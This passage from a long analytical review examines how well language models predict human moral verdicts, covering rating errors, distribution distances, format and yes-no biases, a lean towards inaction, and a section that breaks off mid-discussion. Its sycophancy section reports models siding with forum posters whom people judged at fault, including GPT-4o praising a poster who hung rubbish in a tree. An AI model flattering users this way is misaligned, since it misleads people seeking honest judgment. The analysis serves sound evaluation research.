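GPT-5's ratings had a larger error than GPT-4.5's but correlated more strongly with the human averages. The squared correlation, the share of the variation in human averages that the model's ratings account for, was 0.91 for GPT-5 and 0.89 for GPT-4.5. A researcher who fitted a line to correct the ratings would therefore do slightly better with GPT-5, with a typical remaining error about 10% smaller. Without correction, GPT-4.5 is the better choice. Strimling and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 better captures how behaviours compare with one another but places them less accurately on the scale.

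### How many people a model is worth

Beating every participant sounds close to perfect, but one person's rating is a poor guide to the average of many. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how poor:

1. The median standard error of the human averages was 0.32. This is the typical amount by which an average of about 40 ratings would vary if the researchers repeated the study with new people.
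2. A standard error is the standard deviation of single ratings divided by the square root of their number. Single ratings therefore had a standard deviation of about 0.32 × √40, or 2.0 points.
3. If errors follow a bell curve, their average absolute size is about 0.8 times their standard deviation. A single person's rating would then miss the average by about 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.6 points.
4. By the same rule, a model that knew the true average for the whole population would still miss the recorded one by 0.8 × 0.32, or about 0.26 points. This is the sampling floor.

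GPT-4.5's error of 0.68 is less than half that of a typical person but more than twice the floor of 0.26. Sampling error sometimes adds to the model's own error and sometimes cancels it, so their squares add, and subtracting 0.26 from 0.68 would understate the model's own error. With a perfectly measured average, GPT-4.5's error would fall only to about √(0.68² − 0.26²) = 0.63. Nearly all of the error is therefore the model's own, and collecting more ratings would not remove it.

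The same figures can be used to estimate how many people's average rating would be as accurate as each model. The average of *k* new people would miss the recorded average by about 0.8 × √(2.0²/*k* + 0.32²). This equals GPT-4.5's error of 0.68 when *k* is between six and seven. It takes about five people to match Gemini 2.5 Pro and about four to match GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. This measure is the rater equivalence of Resnick and colleagues, applied to ratings. A researcher who wanted to know what Americans think of singing on a bus would learn about as much from GPT-4.5 as from asking about six of them, which is useful but much less informative than a survey of 40.

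These numbers are approximate because they are based on a typical standard error for every behaviour, when the actual standard errors ranged from 0.04 to 0.53. They are also based on a bell curve, which errors on a scale with fixed ends don't follow exactly. A somewhat different spread of ratings would change "six or seven" to perhaps five or eight, but it wouldn't bring GPT-4.5 near the floor.

### Errors that the models share

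All four models are more than a year old, and some of their mistakes were large. This table shows how far each was above or below the human average on five of the ten behaviours that GPT-4.5 got most wrong:

| | People's average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |
| Reading in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
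| Reading in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |

Strimling and colleagues offer possible explanations, all of them guesses. People may have taken "reading in church" to mean reading hymns or scripture, while three of the models seem to have taken it to mean ignoring the service. This explanation is partly about what the words mean rather than what people approve of. Mumbling sounds rude in general, but it may be the most considerate way to talk in a cinema. The models may also have learned about kissing at the movies from fiction, which rarely mentions the people sitting nearby.

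The models' errors tended to go in the same direction across all 555 behaviours, as the correlations between them show:

| Pair of models | Correlation between their errors |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.29 |

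Some of this overlap comes from sampling error in the human data. If the 40 people who rated a behaviour happened to be unusually tolerant, their average rating is too high and every model appears to underestimate it. The sampling floor implies that this error accounts for only about 0.1 of each correlation, so most of the overlap is real.

Shared errors limit what researchers can gain by combining models. If the four models' errors were independent, averaging their estimates would reduce the error to roughly 0.4 points. With the correlations in the table, averaging would reduce it to only about 0.6, slightly better than GPT-4.5 alone. Agreement among several models is therefore weaker evidence about human opinion than it appears.

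Strimling and colleagues think the shared errors may reflect a limit to what models can learn about social life from text. That is possible, but some results in the table cast doubt on it. GPT-5 was almost exactly right about reading in class, and all three newer models were within about a point on waving to a friend. Models trained on similar text may also share mistakes that are avoidable.

### Whether people and models did the same task

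One objection to comparing the models' scores with people's is that the researchers asked each model to predict the average rating, but asked each person how appropriate the behaviour was. Someone who doesn't mind swearing might rate cursing in a bar at 9 while knowing that most people would rate it nearer 6. If the average is 6.2, that person's rating is off by 2.8 points, but a prediction of 6 would be off by only 0.2. People might therefore predict the average much better than their own ratings suggest.

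Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the difference but argue that the comparison is still meaningful, because someone rating appropriateness is mainly estimating the group's shared norm rather than stating a personal taste. They cite psychological research in which people try to work out others' attitudes when making social judgments.

Their reply is plausible for some behaviours. Someone who rates shouting at a job interview at 0 is probably describing a rule that everyone knows, whether or not they personally care about it. The reply is less convincing where tastes differ. Some of the research they cite is on pluralistic ignorance, in which people misjudge what others privately think. It shows that a person's own view can differ from their idea of the common view, as the objection says. The reply would also be weaker for moral ratings, since someone who thinks eating meat is wrong usually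 knows that most people disagree and does not take their own rating as an estimate of the average.

A direct test would ask people to predict the average too, as Strimling and colleagues recommend. People would probably do better than they did here, but a typical person would have to cut their error from about 1.6 points to below 0.7 to match GPT-4.5. Until someone runs that test, the finding that GPT-4.5 beat all 555 participants shows only that it predicts the average better than any one person's own opinion does. It doesn't show that GPT-4.5 understands the norm better than they do. The objection doesn't affect the estimate that GPT-4.5 predicts the average as well as a survey of six or seven people, because a survey also asks people for their own opinions.

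## Comparing whole distributions of verdicts

A model can match the majority verdict, or come close to the average rating, even if its answers don't split the way people's do. To measure this difference, researchers compare the share of people who give each verdict with the share of the model's answers that give it. On the cancelled move, 60% of people say "acceptable" and 40% say "wrong". Suppose one model answers "acceptable" 70% of the time and another always does.

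Majority scoring gives these models the same score if it uses each model's most common answer, which is "acceptable" for both. But the 70–30 model's split is much closer to the people's.

### Measures of distance

Four measures are common. In the formulas, pⱼ is the share of people who give verdict *j* and qⱼ is the model's share.

- Total variation distance is ½ Σ|pⱼ − qⱼ|. It is the smallest share of the model's answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match, so it runs from 0 to 1.
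- Jensen-Shannon divergence is ½ Σ pⱼ log₂(pⱼ/mⱼ) + ½ Σ qⱼ log₂(qⱼ/mⱼ), where mⱼ is the average of pⱼ and qⱼ. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no verdict in common. Some researchers report its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, which gives larger numbers.
- Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting each share times the number of points it moves along the scale.
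- Cross-entropy, the penalty that Lourie and colleagues used for Scruples, is −Σ pⱼ ln qⱼ in this notation.

| | Model answers 70–30 | Model answers 100–0 | Perfect match (60–40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.008 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Wasserstein ("wrong" = 0, "acceptable" = 1) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.696 | infinite | 0.673 |

With two verdicts, total variation and Wasserstein distance both equal the difference between the model's and humans' shares of "acceptable" answers. On rating scales they can differ, because Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far apart the ratings are. If everyone rates an act 3 out of 5, a model that always answers 4 and a model that always answers 5 both have a total variation distance of 1, but their Wasserstein distances are 1 and 2.

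The measures also differ in how they treat large errors. The 100–0 model is four times as far from people as the 70–30 model by total variation, but about 30 times as far by Jensen-Shannon divergence. Its cross-entropy is infinite because it assigns zero probability to a verdict that 40% of people gave. Cross-entropy also ranks a 50–50 answer (0.693) slightly ahead of a 70–30 one, although both are ten points off, because it penalizes overconfidence more than caution.

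*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of how well models predict the answers of groups of people, uses total variation because it is easy to interpret and stays finite when a model gives an answer zero probability. In the same study, total variation correlated closely with Jensen-Shannon divergence (0.92).

### Three ways to get a model's distribution

Researchers can get a distribution from a model by asking it the same question many times, reading the probabilities it assigns to the answer options, or asking it to state what percentage of people would choose each option. These methods can give very different distributions for the same model.

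Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked models to predict how groups such as Democrats or women answer survey questions. The questions covered political opinions, cultural values and books, so the results are only indirect evidence about moral verdicts. GPT-4's average total variation distance from the human answers was 0.550 when measured from the probabilities it assigned to the options, and 0.229 when it stated percentages. Giving every option an equal share would have scored 0.363, which is better than GPT-4's option probabilities. Those probabilities were too concentrated on one or two answers. Spreading them out with a higher temperature reduced GPT-4's distance to 0.273 but hardly helped Llama 3 70B.

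Ignorance about the groups can't be the only cause. In another test, Meister and colleagues told a model the exact odds of a biased coin and asked it to simulate a flip. The probabilities it assigned to heads and tails were far from those odds. When the model wrote out 30 flips or stated the percentages, it came much closer.

Later work supports using stated percentages for instruction-tuned models. Hu and colleagues found that stated percentages performed better than option probabilities for every instruction-tuned model they compared, and *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses them for the same reason. Option probabilities do work reasonably well for base models.

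The best evidence on moral judgments comes from Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*. They collected ratings of 144 moral scenarios from 727 people in the United States, on a scale from −4 to 4. For repeated sampling, they asked each model to rate each scenario 500 times. They also asked models to state the share of people who would give each rating, or to estimate only the mean and standard deviation, which the researchers turned into a bell curve cut off at the ends of the scale. These are the average total variation distances:

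| | Repeated sampling | Stated shares | Stated mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.37 |

Repeated sampling did worst for every model. Stated shares worked best for GPT-5, but the weaker models did better when they had to estimate only two numbers. Qwen3 gave usable shares for only 81 of the 144 scenarios. Its stated shares were somewhat closer to people's than its samples were by total variation, but further away by Wasserstein distance (1.92 compared with 1.16), so the shares it misplaced were further from where they belonged.

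The comparison is flawed because the prompts differed in wording as well as method. The repeated prompt asked how ethical the scenario was, while the others asked how a sample of people would rate it. A second test by Dillion and colleagues largely avoids this problem. They gave GPT-4.1 36 questions from an international survey on family values and asked it, 500 times per question, to answer as one randomly selected participant. The distance between these answers and the pooled answers of 32 countries was 0.52, compared with 0.13 when the model stated the share of people who would give each answer. So even when the prompt asks about people, the model's answers are too uniform if it produces them one at a time.

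### Knowing that people are divided

If 60% of people accept the cancelled move, a model may state that percentage correctly but answer "acceptable" every time it is asked for its own verdict. Its distance from people is then zero when measured by stated percentages and 0.40 when measured by repeated sampling. Both figures are correct, because stated percentages test whether the model can predict the division among people, while repeated sampling tests whether its own answers are divided.

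Meister and colleagues call a related difference the knowledge-to-simulation gap. They had models write out 30 simulated answers in one go, and found that these were further from the human distribution than the percentages the models stated, by 21% for GPT-4 and 44% for Claude 3 Opus. Some of this is probably chance, since even 30 random draws from the correct distribution would miss it by 0.115 on average. If the models' sequences behaved like random draws, chance would explain about half of GPT-4's gap and a quarter of Claude's.

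Models are also imperfect at predicting how much people disagree. Across Dillion and colleagues' scenarios, GPT-5's estimates of the spread of people's ratings had a correlation of 0.53 with the actual spread, so they account for a little over a quarter of its variation. People aren't very good at this either. When Meister and colleagues asked crowd workers to predict the survey answers, their predictions were an average distance of 0.250 from the actual answers, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4 on the same two sets of questions.

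A model shouldn't necessarily divide its own verdicts the way people do. A chatbot that reproduced the 60–40 split would randomly tell 60 of 100 users in the same situation that cancelling was acceptable and the other 40 that it was wrong. None of them would learn that people disagree. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that users often see only one reply, and suggest that a model could present several moral views in it. The model would then need to know how people divide, and asking it repeatedly for a verdict doesn't test whether it does.

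A lack of variation in a model's answers still matters, because a chatbot that gives everyone the same verdict on a contested question may push many people towards one side. Researchers who use models to simulate survey participants also need varied answers, although they could get these by asking a model what percentage of people would give each answer, then sampling from those percentages with a random number generator.

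### Results on the Moral Dilemma Dataset

Russo and colleagues tested whether models' own verdicts divide like people's. Their Moral Dilemma Dataset contains 1,618 rewritten forum dilemmas and 51,776 human verdicts. They asked each model whether it judged the main actor's behaviour acceptable, repeating the question about 32 times per dilemma to match the number of human verdicts. They measured the gap on each dilemma as the absolute difference between the share of people and the share of runs that answered "acceptable", which is the total variation distance.

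They tried ten models, and also a panel in which different models supplied the answers to each dilemma. These are the average gaps for the panel and some of the models:

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| o1 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| o3-mini | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.31 | 0.36 |

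The three OpenAI models were the best single models, with a gap that Russo and colleagues summarise as 0.25. The panel probably did better because its members tend toward different verdicts, so its answers are divided even when each member's are not. Models given the age and gender of typical commenters did no better than the best single models.

The gap was small when nearly everyone agreed and grew as opinion became more divided. Near an even split, it reached about 0.34 for the OpenAI models and 0.30 for the panel. Russo and colleagues conclude that models reproduce human judgments only when consensus is high. They presented these results at a conference in March 2026, but the models date from early 2025 or before.

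### How much of the gap comes from the measure

Part of the gap comes from the sampling floor. For an evenly split dilemma with 32 verdicts, it works out as follows:

1. The share of "acceptable" among 32 people varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 32), or 0.088.
2. The share among 32 runs of the model varies by the same amount. The difference between the two shares therefore has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.088, or 0.125.
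3. The average size of such a difference, ignoring its direction, is about 0.8 times its standard deviation, or 0.10.

The floor is lower when people mostly agree, and it averages about 0.08 if dilemmas are spread evenly over all consensus levels. Chance therefore explains only a small part of the models' gaps. Because the squares of the errors add, removing 0.10 of sampling error from a gap of 0.34 would still leave more than 0.3.

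The rise in the gap on divided dilemmas is harder to interpret, because any model that gives consistent verdicts will show a similar rise. For example, a model that always gives the majority verdict has a gap of one minus the consensus level, so it would score 0.05 where 95% of people agree and 0.45 where 55% do.

Russo and colleagues sorted the dilemmas into five bands by consensus level, with almost exactly the same number in each. This makes it possible to estimate how some simple strategies would score:

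| | Most divided band (50–60% consensus) | All dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the public exactly, 32 runs | about 0.10 | about 0.08 |
| Always gives the majority verdict | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Reports 50% for every dilemma | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI models | about 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Panel | about 0.30 | 0.22 |

(Reporting 50% beats an exact match in the most divided band because the dilemmas are there precisely because their recorded votes were close to even.)

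The average gap of 0.25 is therefore not very impressive, since a program that reported 50% for every dilemma would score the same. But that program would be off by about 0.45 on the dilemmas where people nearly all agree, and the models did well on those, so the breakdown by consensus level is much more informative than the average.

The OpenAI models' answers were partly divided. Their gap of 0.34 in the most divided band is smaller than the 0.45 that a model would get by siding with the majority on every run. A model could produce this gap by giving the same verdict on every run for about two-thirds of these dilemmas and splitting roughly evenly on the rest. This fits Russo and colleagues' observation that models often settled on a single verdict for divided dilemmas, usually "acceptable".

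At temperature zero, part of the gap for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes from siding with the minority. A model gives nearly the same verdict every time at that setting, so one that always sided with the majority would score about 0.25. GPT-4o mini scored 0.34 and Claude 0.41, so they must have disagreed with the majority fairly often. If these disagreements were spread evenly across the consensus levels, they would occur on about 18% of dilemmas for GPT-4o mini and about 32% for Claude.

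These estimates assume that the bands have the edges Russo and colleagues give. The bands contain 324, 324, 324, 323 and 323 dilemmas, as they would if all 1,618 were ranked and split into fifths. If Russo and colleagues did that, the real edges may differ somewhat from those given, and the figures for the simple strategies would change.

Russo and colleagues also tried to close the gap by giving models profiles of the values people mention on each topic. They report that this cut the average gap from 0.22 to 0.08, and the gap on the most divided dilemmas from 0.31 to 0.05. These results look too good, because a model that matched the public exactly would average about 0.08, and 0.05 is below the floor of 0.10 for 32 verdicts. Even an exact match would need about 127 verdicts per dilemma to get a gap that small. The most divided dilemmas may have received far more votes than the rest, but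 until someone explains the 0.05, it is weak evidence that the method works that well.

### Whose verdicts, and on what text

The human verdicts in this dataset come from people who comment on r/AmITheAsshole. The forum has over 22 million subscribers, but Russo and colleagues note that its users skew towards people who are online, expressive and comfortable discussing personal experiences in public, so the wider public's verdicts might be distributed differently. The dilemmas also come from people who asked strangers to judge them.

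The filtering may matter as much as the choice of forum. It kept only the 7.2% of the original 22,451 posts whose rewritten versions GPT-4o mini never recognised, and these posts may be unusual in other ways. Another model might also recognise some of them.

People and models also read different texts. The commenters judged the original post, written by someone involved, while the models judged a short retelling in the third person. One retelling describes a 16-year-old cashier whose older sister, a supervisor at the same restaurant, files a disciplinary report against her for breaking a rule she didn't know about. The prompt asks about "the main actor", but the retelling doesn't say who wrote the post. If the commenters were judging the supervisor and a model judged the cashier, any difference between their verdicts would count towards the gap even though they were answering different questions.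 Having people judge the retellings would show how much this matters.

### SimBench

Hu and colleagues tested models on a much wider range of questions with SimBench, which combines 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, personality tests, gambles and crash dilemmas from the Moral Machine. Most of the benchmark is not about morality. The prompt describes a group, such as users of the Moral Machine website, and an instruction-tuned model estimates what percentage of the group would choose each option. SimBench therefore tests whether these models can predict how people divide, not whether the models' own verdicts divide in the same way.

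The score compares the model's distance from people with that of a uniform guess, which gives every option the same share:

S = 100 × (1 − TV(people, model) / TV(people, uniform))

A perfect prediction scores 100, a uniform guess scores 0, and anything worse than a uniform guess scores below 0. The formula is unstable when people are closely divided. On the cancelled move, the uniform guess is only 0.1 away from people's verdicts, so a 70–30 prediction would score 0 and a 100–0 prediction would score −300. If people were evenly divided, the formula would divide by zero. Hu and colleagues therefore divide by the uniform guess's average distance over the whole dataset instead. If that average were 0.25, the two predictions would score 60 and −60.

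Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of the 45 models, with 40.8 out of 100. Its average total variation distance was 0.191, compared with 0.348 for the uniform guess. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 each scored about 34.5, and ten models scored below zero. Scores generally rose with model size, but letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason before answering lowered its score slightly, to 39.5. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier.

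Models also can't score 100 on some datasets, because the human shares are uncertain. The questions about gambles average only 17 responses each. Each crash dilemma has at least 100, so chance would account for a distance of at most about 0.04.

The leading models scored lower on the crash dilemmas and gambles than on most opinion surveys. Hu and colleagues suggest that models are better at predicting what people say they value than what they choose. But some of the difference may come from the scoring formula. In a two-option dilemma, people's choices are often fairly close to 50–50, so the uniform guess is hard to beat. Survey questions with five or six options usually leave more room to improve on it. In a regression that accounted for how divided people were, models' total variation distance was 0.04 lower on the crash dilemmas than on Afrobarometer, an African opinion survey on which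 the leading models scored well. So the lower scores are weak evidence that models have particular trouble with moral choices.

### Why instruction tuning can hurt

Hu and colleagues also compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They grouped the questions by normalised entropy, a measure of disagreement that is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when answers are spread evenly over the options. Instruction tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as people became more divided and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, above which tuning lowered scores.

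For a yes-or-no question, an entropy of 0.8 is a split of only about 76 to 24. The cancelled move has an entropy of 0.97. If the pattern holds for moral verdicts, instruction tuning would make predictions worse whenever more than about a quarter of people disagree with the majority.

The proposed explanation is that the two stages of training reward different things. A base model learns to predict text that people wrote, and training penalises it heavily for assigning low probability to something they often say. If 40% of writers call an act wrong, a model that assigned no probability to "wrong" would have an infinite penalty, so it learns to assign some probability to every common answer, which Hu and colleagues call mass-covering. This stage minimises Σ p log(p/q), where p is the distribution in the text and q is the model's.

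Further training with human feedback reverses the roles of the model and target distributions. It minimises Σ q log(q/σ), where σ is a target distribution that favours highly rated answers. This penalises the model for giving answers that are unlikely under the target, but much less for omitting answers that the target includes. With a 60–40 target, always answering "acceptable" gives a loss of only ln(1/0.6), or 0.51. Hu and colleagues call this mode-seeking, because the model can concentrate on the most favoured answer.

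The target must matter as well as the direction of the penalty, because on a single yes-or-no question a sufficiently flexible model would minimise either penalty by matching its target exactly. Suppose a base model answers "acceptable" 60% of the time, and the ratings used in training multiply the odds of "acceptable" over "wrong" by seven. The new target is then 91% "acceptable", and a model that matched it perfectly would still have lost most of the minority view.

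To estimate the size of these effects, Hu and colleagues split the average change in score into two parts. Instruction tuning made models' predictions less spread out, which lowered the average score by 1.74 points. Its other effects raised the score by 6.46 points, for a net gain of 4.72. They attribute the gain mostly to better instruction following. But they used option probabilities for base models and stated percentages for instruction-tuned models, so some of the 6.46 points could come from the difference in method.

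The advantage of base models on divided questions is also less impressive than it sounds, because a good part of it probably comes from spreading probability almost evenly over the options. A model that does this will score well whenever people are evenly divided, without identifying which questions divide them, just as the program that always reports 50% does well on the most divided forum dilemmas. The best base model scored only 15.9 overall, which supports this explanation.

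Other kinds of further training can preserve more variety. Centaur, the Llama model trained on psychology experiments, scored 8.5 on SimBench, compared with 1.2 for the base model and 16.6 for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Unlike the instruction-tuned version, it did better on questions that divided people more.

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which covers economic games and personality surveys, found a similar contrast with newer models. The standard deviation of responses from Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro was 53%, 63% and 70% of the human figure, while Centaur's was 93%. The best model's Wasserstein distance was on average 4.6 times the sampling floor, which was calculated by resampling the human responses. But most of the tasks asked models to predict particular individuals from limited information. When little is known about someone, the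 safest guess is close to the average, so even an excellent predictor's answers would vary less than people's do. This accounts for some of the missing variety, and the figures don't show how much would remain if the models had been asked only how people's responses were distributed.

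## What the remaining gap consists of

Part of the gap between a model's moral judgments and people's comes from the human data, part from how researchers ask the question, and part from the model itself. Developers also make some models depart from public opinion on purpose. Researchers need to know the cause to decide whether to collect more human verdicts, which can help if the survey was too small, or to retrain the model, which can help if it is biased.

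### Splitting a gap into parts

Suppose the public's ratings of the cancelled move, on a scale from 0 (completely wrong) to 10 (completely fine), would have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. A researcher compares the average rating from 25 people with a model's rating. The model's ratings are 5, 7, 8 and 8 for four different wordings of the question.

The expected squared gap between one of the model's ratings and the researcher's average is:

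(M − H)² + V + s²/n

M is the model's average over the wordings, H is the average for the whole public, V is the variance of the model's ratings, s is the standard deviation of people's ratings and n is the number of people. The first term is the squared bias, which in the example is (7 − 5)² = 4. V is 1.5 and s²/n is 4/25 = 0.16, so the total is 5.66, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 2.4 points.

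| Part of the gap | How to measure it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Too few human verdicts | Divide the variance of people's ratings by the number of people | 0.16 |
| Instability | Ask in several wordings and orders, and take the variance | 1.50 |
| Steady lean | Average over the wordings, subtract people's average and square the result | 4.00 |
| Population mismatch | Compare the model with each group of people separately | some of the 4.00 |
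| Intended departure | Compare the gap with what the developers said they wanted | some of the 4.00 |

Surveying more people would hardly reduce the gap. Averaging over many wordings would remove about a quarter of the squared gap, but neither change would remove the two-point lean.

The formula can't divide that lean any further. Suppose young adults would rate the cancelled move at 6.5 and the model mostly resembles young adults. Then 1.5 of the two points come from a population mismatch and 0.5 from something else. (These parts add up in points but not in squares, since 1.5² + 0.5² is only 2.5.)

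The formula also counts all variation in the model's answers as error, which is right when the model is compared with the average human answer but not when it is compared with the full distribution of human answers.

### Answers that change with the format

Trivial formatting changes can alter a model's moral verdicts. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments could not be upheld.

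*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) measured several of these effects separately. The study put 20 moral dilemmas to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 1.35 million trials. Huang asked both "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?", and varied whether "yes" or "no" came first in the prompt. A consistent model that says "yes" to one question says "no" to the other. The bias is how much more often a model supports a course of action when supporting it means saying "yes" than when it means saying "no". It runs from −1 to 1, and negative values mean a bias towards "no".

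Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning switched off, had a bias of −0.91 when "yes" came first. Huang's figures imply a bias of −0.49 when "no" came first, which splits the −0.91 into two parts:

- The pull of the word "no" is the average of the two: (−0.91 − 0.49) / 2 = −0.70.
- The pull of the second printed position is half their difference: (−0.91 + 0.49) / 2 = −0.21.

Sonnet 4.5 would have appeared to oppose most of the proposed actions if asked only whether it approved of them, and to support most of them if asked only whether it opposed them. Letting the model reason first reduced this bias to about −0.2.

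GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, had a bias of only −0.08 and would pass an ordinary consistency check. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, Luna tended to choose the answer that affirmed the question, with a pull of 0.42. In the yes-or-no version, a pull towards the word "no" presumably offset this.

The format mattered most on dilemmas where a model's answers were closely split, and hardly at all where they strongly favored one option. Testing only clear-cut cases would therefore make a model look more stable than it is. Huang's remedy is to let the model answer in its own words and have a second model record the decision. When two models from different companies recorded the decisions, they agreed on 99.3% of the answers.

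### Leaning towards inaction

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models prefer doing nothing, using pairs of questions about the same situation. In one pair, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend is waiting for instructions, and the model must say whether to have the deer killed. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the model must say whether to stop the friend. A model that answers "no" both times chooses inaction in both versions, even though this leaves the deer to suffer in the first and lets it be killed in the second.

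| | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Same outcome in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

A model that answered at random would choose inaction in both versions 25% of the time, so a rate of 30% alone is not evidence of a preference for inaction. Comparing the first two columns is more informative. Gemma 3 27B chose inaction in both versions six times as often as it chose action in both, while Gemini 2.0 Flash chose action in both more often.

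These rates would be lower on most dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios on which AI personas following different moral philosophies disagreed. Across the eight models, double inaction averaged about 30% on those scenarios but about 17% on a random sample from the full pool.

The deer example also shows that whether a model seems unstable or consistently biased depends on what the researcher records. A model that always answers "no" is perfectly consistent if the researcher records whether it says to act, but completely inconsistent if the researcher records whether it says the deer should die.

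People also tend to prefer inaction, but Lee and colleagues did not test them. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with a representative US sample of 285 people and found that the models preferred inaction more strongly. Two further studies, with 474 and 491 people, replicated the result, the second using everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

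Cheung and colleagues also found that most of the models favoured the answer "no", whatever the question. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, switching whether "yes" or "no" meant approval shifted people's verdicts on the Reddit dilemmas by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7 points. Huang's results suggest that this bias varies widely among newer models, since it was very strong in Sonnet 4.5 and almost absent in Luna.

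A tendency towards inaction can look like altruism. Cheung and colleagues found the models more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. But 404 Media reports that on questions about helping others, the models chose the altruistic option 99.25% of the time when it meant changing nothing and about half the time when it required action. People chose it about half the time in both cases. By those figures, all of the models' extra altruism came from cases in which the altruistic option was to do nothing.

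Chatbot training is a likely cause. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a comparison of three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had both biases, while the base model and Centaur, the version trained on psychology experiments, had neither. This is good evidence about one family of models, but other companies train their chatbots differently.

Some chatbots don't lean towards inaction. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, researchers asked two OpenAI models 1,000 times whether to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley towards fewer people. GPT-4o answered "yes" 41.5% of the time and o1-mini 99.2%. Averaging the two would hide this difference, so it is best to report each model's lean separately.

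### Siding with the user

Many people ask chatbots about their own conflicts, and a model may favour the person asking. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

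An earlier test, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), found an average of 42% across eight models, ranging from 18% to 65%. In one post, someone found no bins in a park and left their rubbish hanging from a tree branch. The top comment blamed the poster, saying visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o replied that the poster was not at fault and called the intention to clean up "commendable".

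The forum had blamed the poster in every post behind the 51% figure, so any mistake a model made had to be in the poster's favour. The figure therefore does not directly measure favouritism. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's sample, the forum cleared 76% of all posters, so a program that cleared posters at random at that rate would also clear 76% of those the forum blamed. To detect favouritism, researchers also need to know how often a model blames posters whom the forum cleared. The 2025 dataset allows this because its 4,000 posts are split evenly between the two verdicts.

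Even a model that clearly leans towards posters may be lenient towards everyone. A lenient model would excuse the rubbish in the tree no matter who described it, while a model that favours users would be harsher when the user is a bystander. Retelling the story in the third person would help separate the two. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) gives some reason to expect a difference, citing earlier work in which models' agreement with a belief depended on whether it was the user's or someone else's.

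Whatever its cause, this lean probably won't disappear on its own. In experiments with 2,405 participants, Cheng and colleagues found that people rated affirming replies as higher in quality and placed more trust in the models that gave them, even though those replies contradicted the forum's verdict. People's ratings of replies and their verdicts on cases are therefore different measures of human judgment, and training a model to do well on one can make it do worse on the other.

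### Responding to a change in the case

A model's verdict should stay the same when only the wording of a case changes, but it should sometimes change when the facts do. GPT-4o-mini's verdict was too stable when "wrongfully convicted" became "rightfully convicted".

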